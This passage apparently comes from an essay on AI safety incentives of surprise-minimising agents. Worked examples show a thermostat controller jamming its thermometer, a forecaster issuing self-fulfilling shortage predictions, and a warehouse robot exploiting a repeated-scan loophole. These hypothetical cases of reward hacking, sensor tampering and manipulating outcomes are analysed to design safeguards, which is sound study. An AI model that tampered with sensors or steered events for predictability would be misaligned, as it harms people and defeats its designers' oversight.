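| Minimise expected free energy, fixed reference | 0.07 bits | 0.15 bits | None |

The first two controllers have the same incentive to tamper, and both would have to produce a false reading of "mild". The controller with the learned reference could tamper more easily because any constant reading will do. It could jam the thermometer at "cold", or cut its wire if a dead sensor always gives the same value, without understanding what the designer wanted. An accidental fault that froze the reading would also improve its score, so it would have no reason to get the thermometer repaired.

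The last controller heats the room instead of jamming the thermometer because a working thermometer provides information about the room, worth 0.29 bits here, and a jammed one provides none. This agrees with Ring and Orseau's point about knowledge-seeking agents, but the protection is weak and most likely to fail when the room is hard to heat. If heating produced "mild" only 80% of the time, its expected free energy would rise to 0.26 bits, and the controller would do better by jamming the thermometer.

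A designer can reduce the problem by scoring the agent's beliefs about the room's temperature instead of the thermometer reading. This helps only if the agent's model includes the tampering, so that after jamming the thermometer it still believes the room is cold. A reward based on the same beliefs would give equal protection.

An agent that minimises surprise can also score well without altering its sensors, by making the world easier to predict. *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a story by Abram Demski, describes a machine built to make accurate predictions. People act on its predictions, so some come true because the machine made them. Its makers begin to worry that a machine selected for accuracy could favour self-fulfilling predictions and a more predictable world, regardless of whether that world is good for people.

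Suppose a system forecasts bread shortages. If it announces a shortage, people rush to the shops and the shortage happens 99% of the time. If it announces that there will be plenty of bread, people shop normally and there is enough 90% of the time. If the system gives these probabilities honestly, its average surprise is 0.08 bits after the first announcement and 0.47 bits after the second, so a system that chose its announcements to minimise surprise would cause shortages. This failure is hard to notice from the system's accuracy because every sensor works and the forecasts are well calibrated.

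A predictive system has an incentive to make events more predictable only if it chooses its predictions partly for their effects. A language model in pretraining doesn't have this incentive, because it can't change the text it predicts. The incentive could appear if developers trained a forecaster by scoring its predictions after people had acted on them, since training would then favour predictions that had made events more predictable.

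An explicit reward for bread on the shelves would not favour shortages. It would have its own loopholes, such as bread that stays on the shelves because it is too expensive, but a designer who sees this happen can change the reward to count meals instead. Predictability has no connection to what people want unless the designer adds one with a fixed preference or a reward.

Surprise minimisation may be more useful as a safeguard for an explicit reward. Berseth and colleagues suggest that an agent that avoids unusual states might do less harm when its reward is misspecified, since many loopholes involve behaviour that is rare in normal operation. How well this works depends on the reference distribution, which determines which states count as unusual.

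Suppose a warehouse robot earns a point for each parcel it scans and, after 100 steps of normal work, discovers that scanning one parcel repeatedly earns two extra points per step. Its model has only two categories, normal work and repeated scanning, and estimates their probabilities with add-one counts. The first repeated scan has a surprise of 4.62 nats. If the model keeps learning, the surprise falls to 0.70 nats by the hundredth repeated scan, for a total of 136 nats. If the designer deducts one point per nat, the 200 extra points exceed the penalty. If the designer instead freezes the model after the normal work, the penalty stays at 4.62 points per step and totals 462, so the robot does better by returning to normal work.

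A frozen reference therefore protects much better against this loophole, provided the sensors can tell repeated scanning from normal work. But it would equally penalise a faster way of sorting parcels that the robot had never tried during those first 100 steps.
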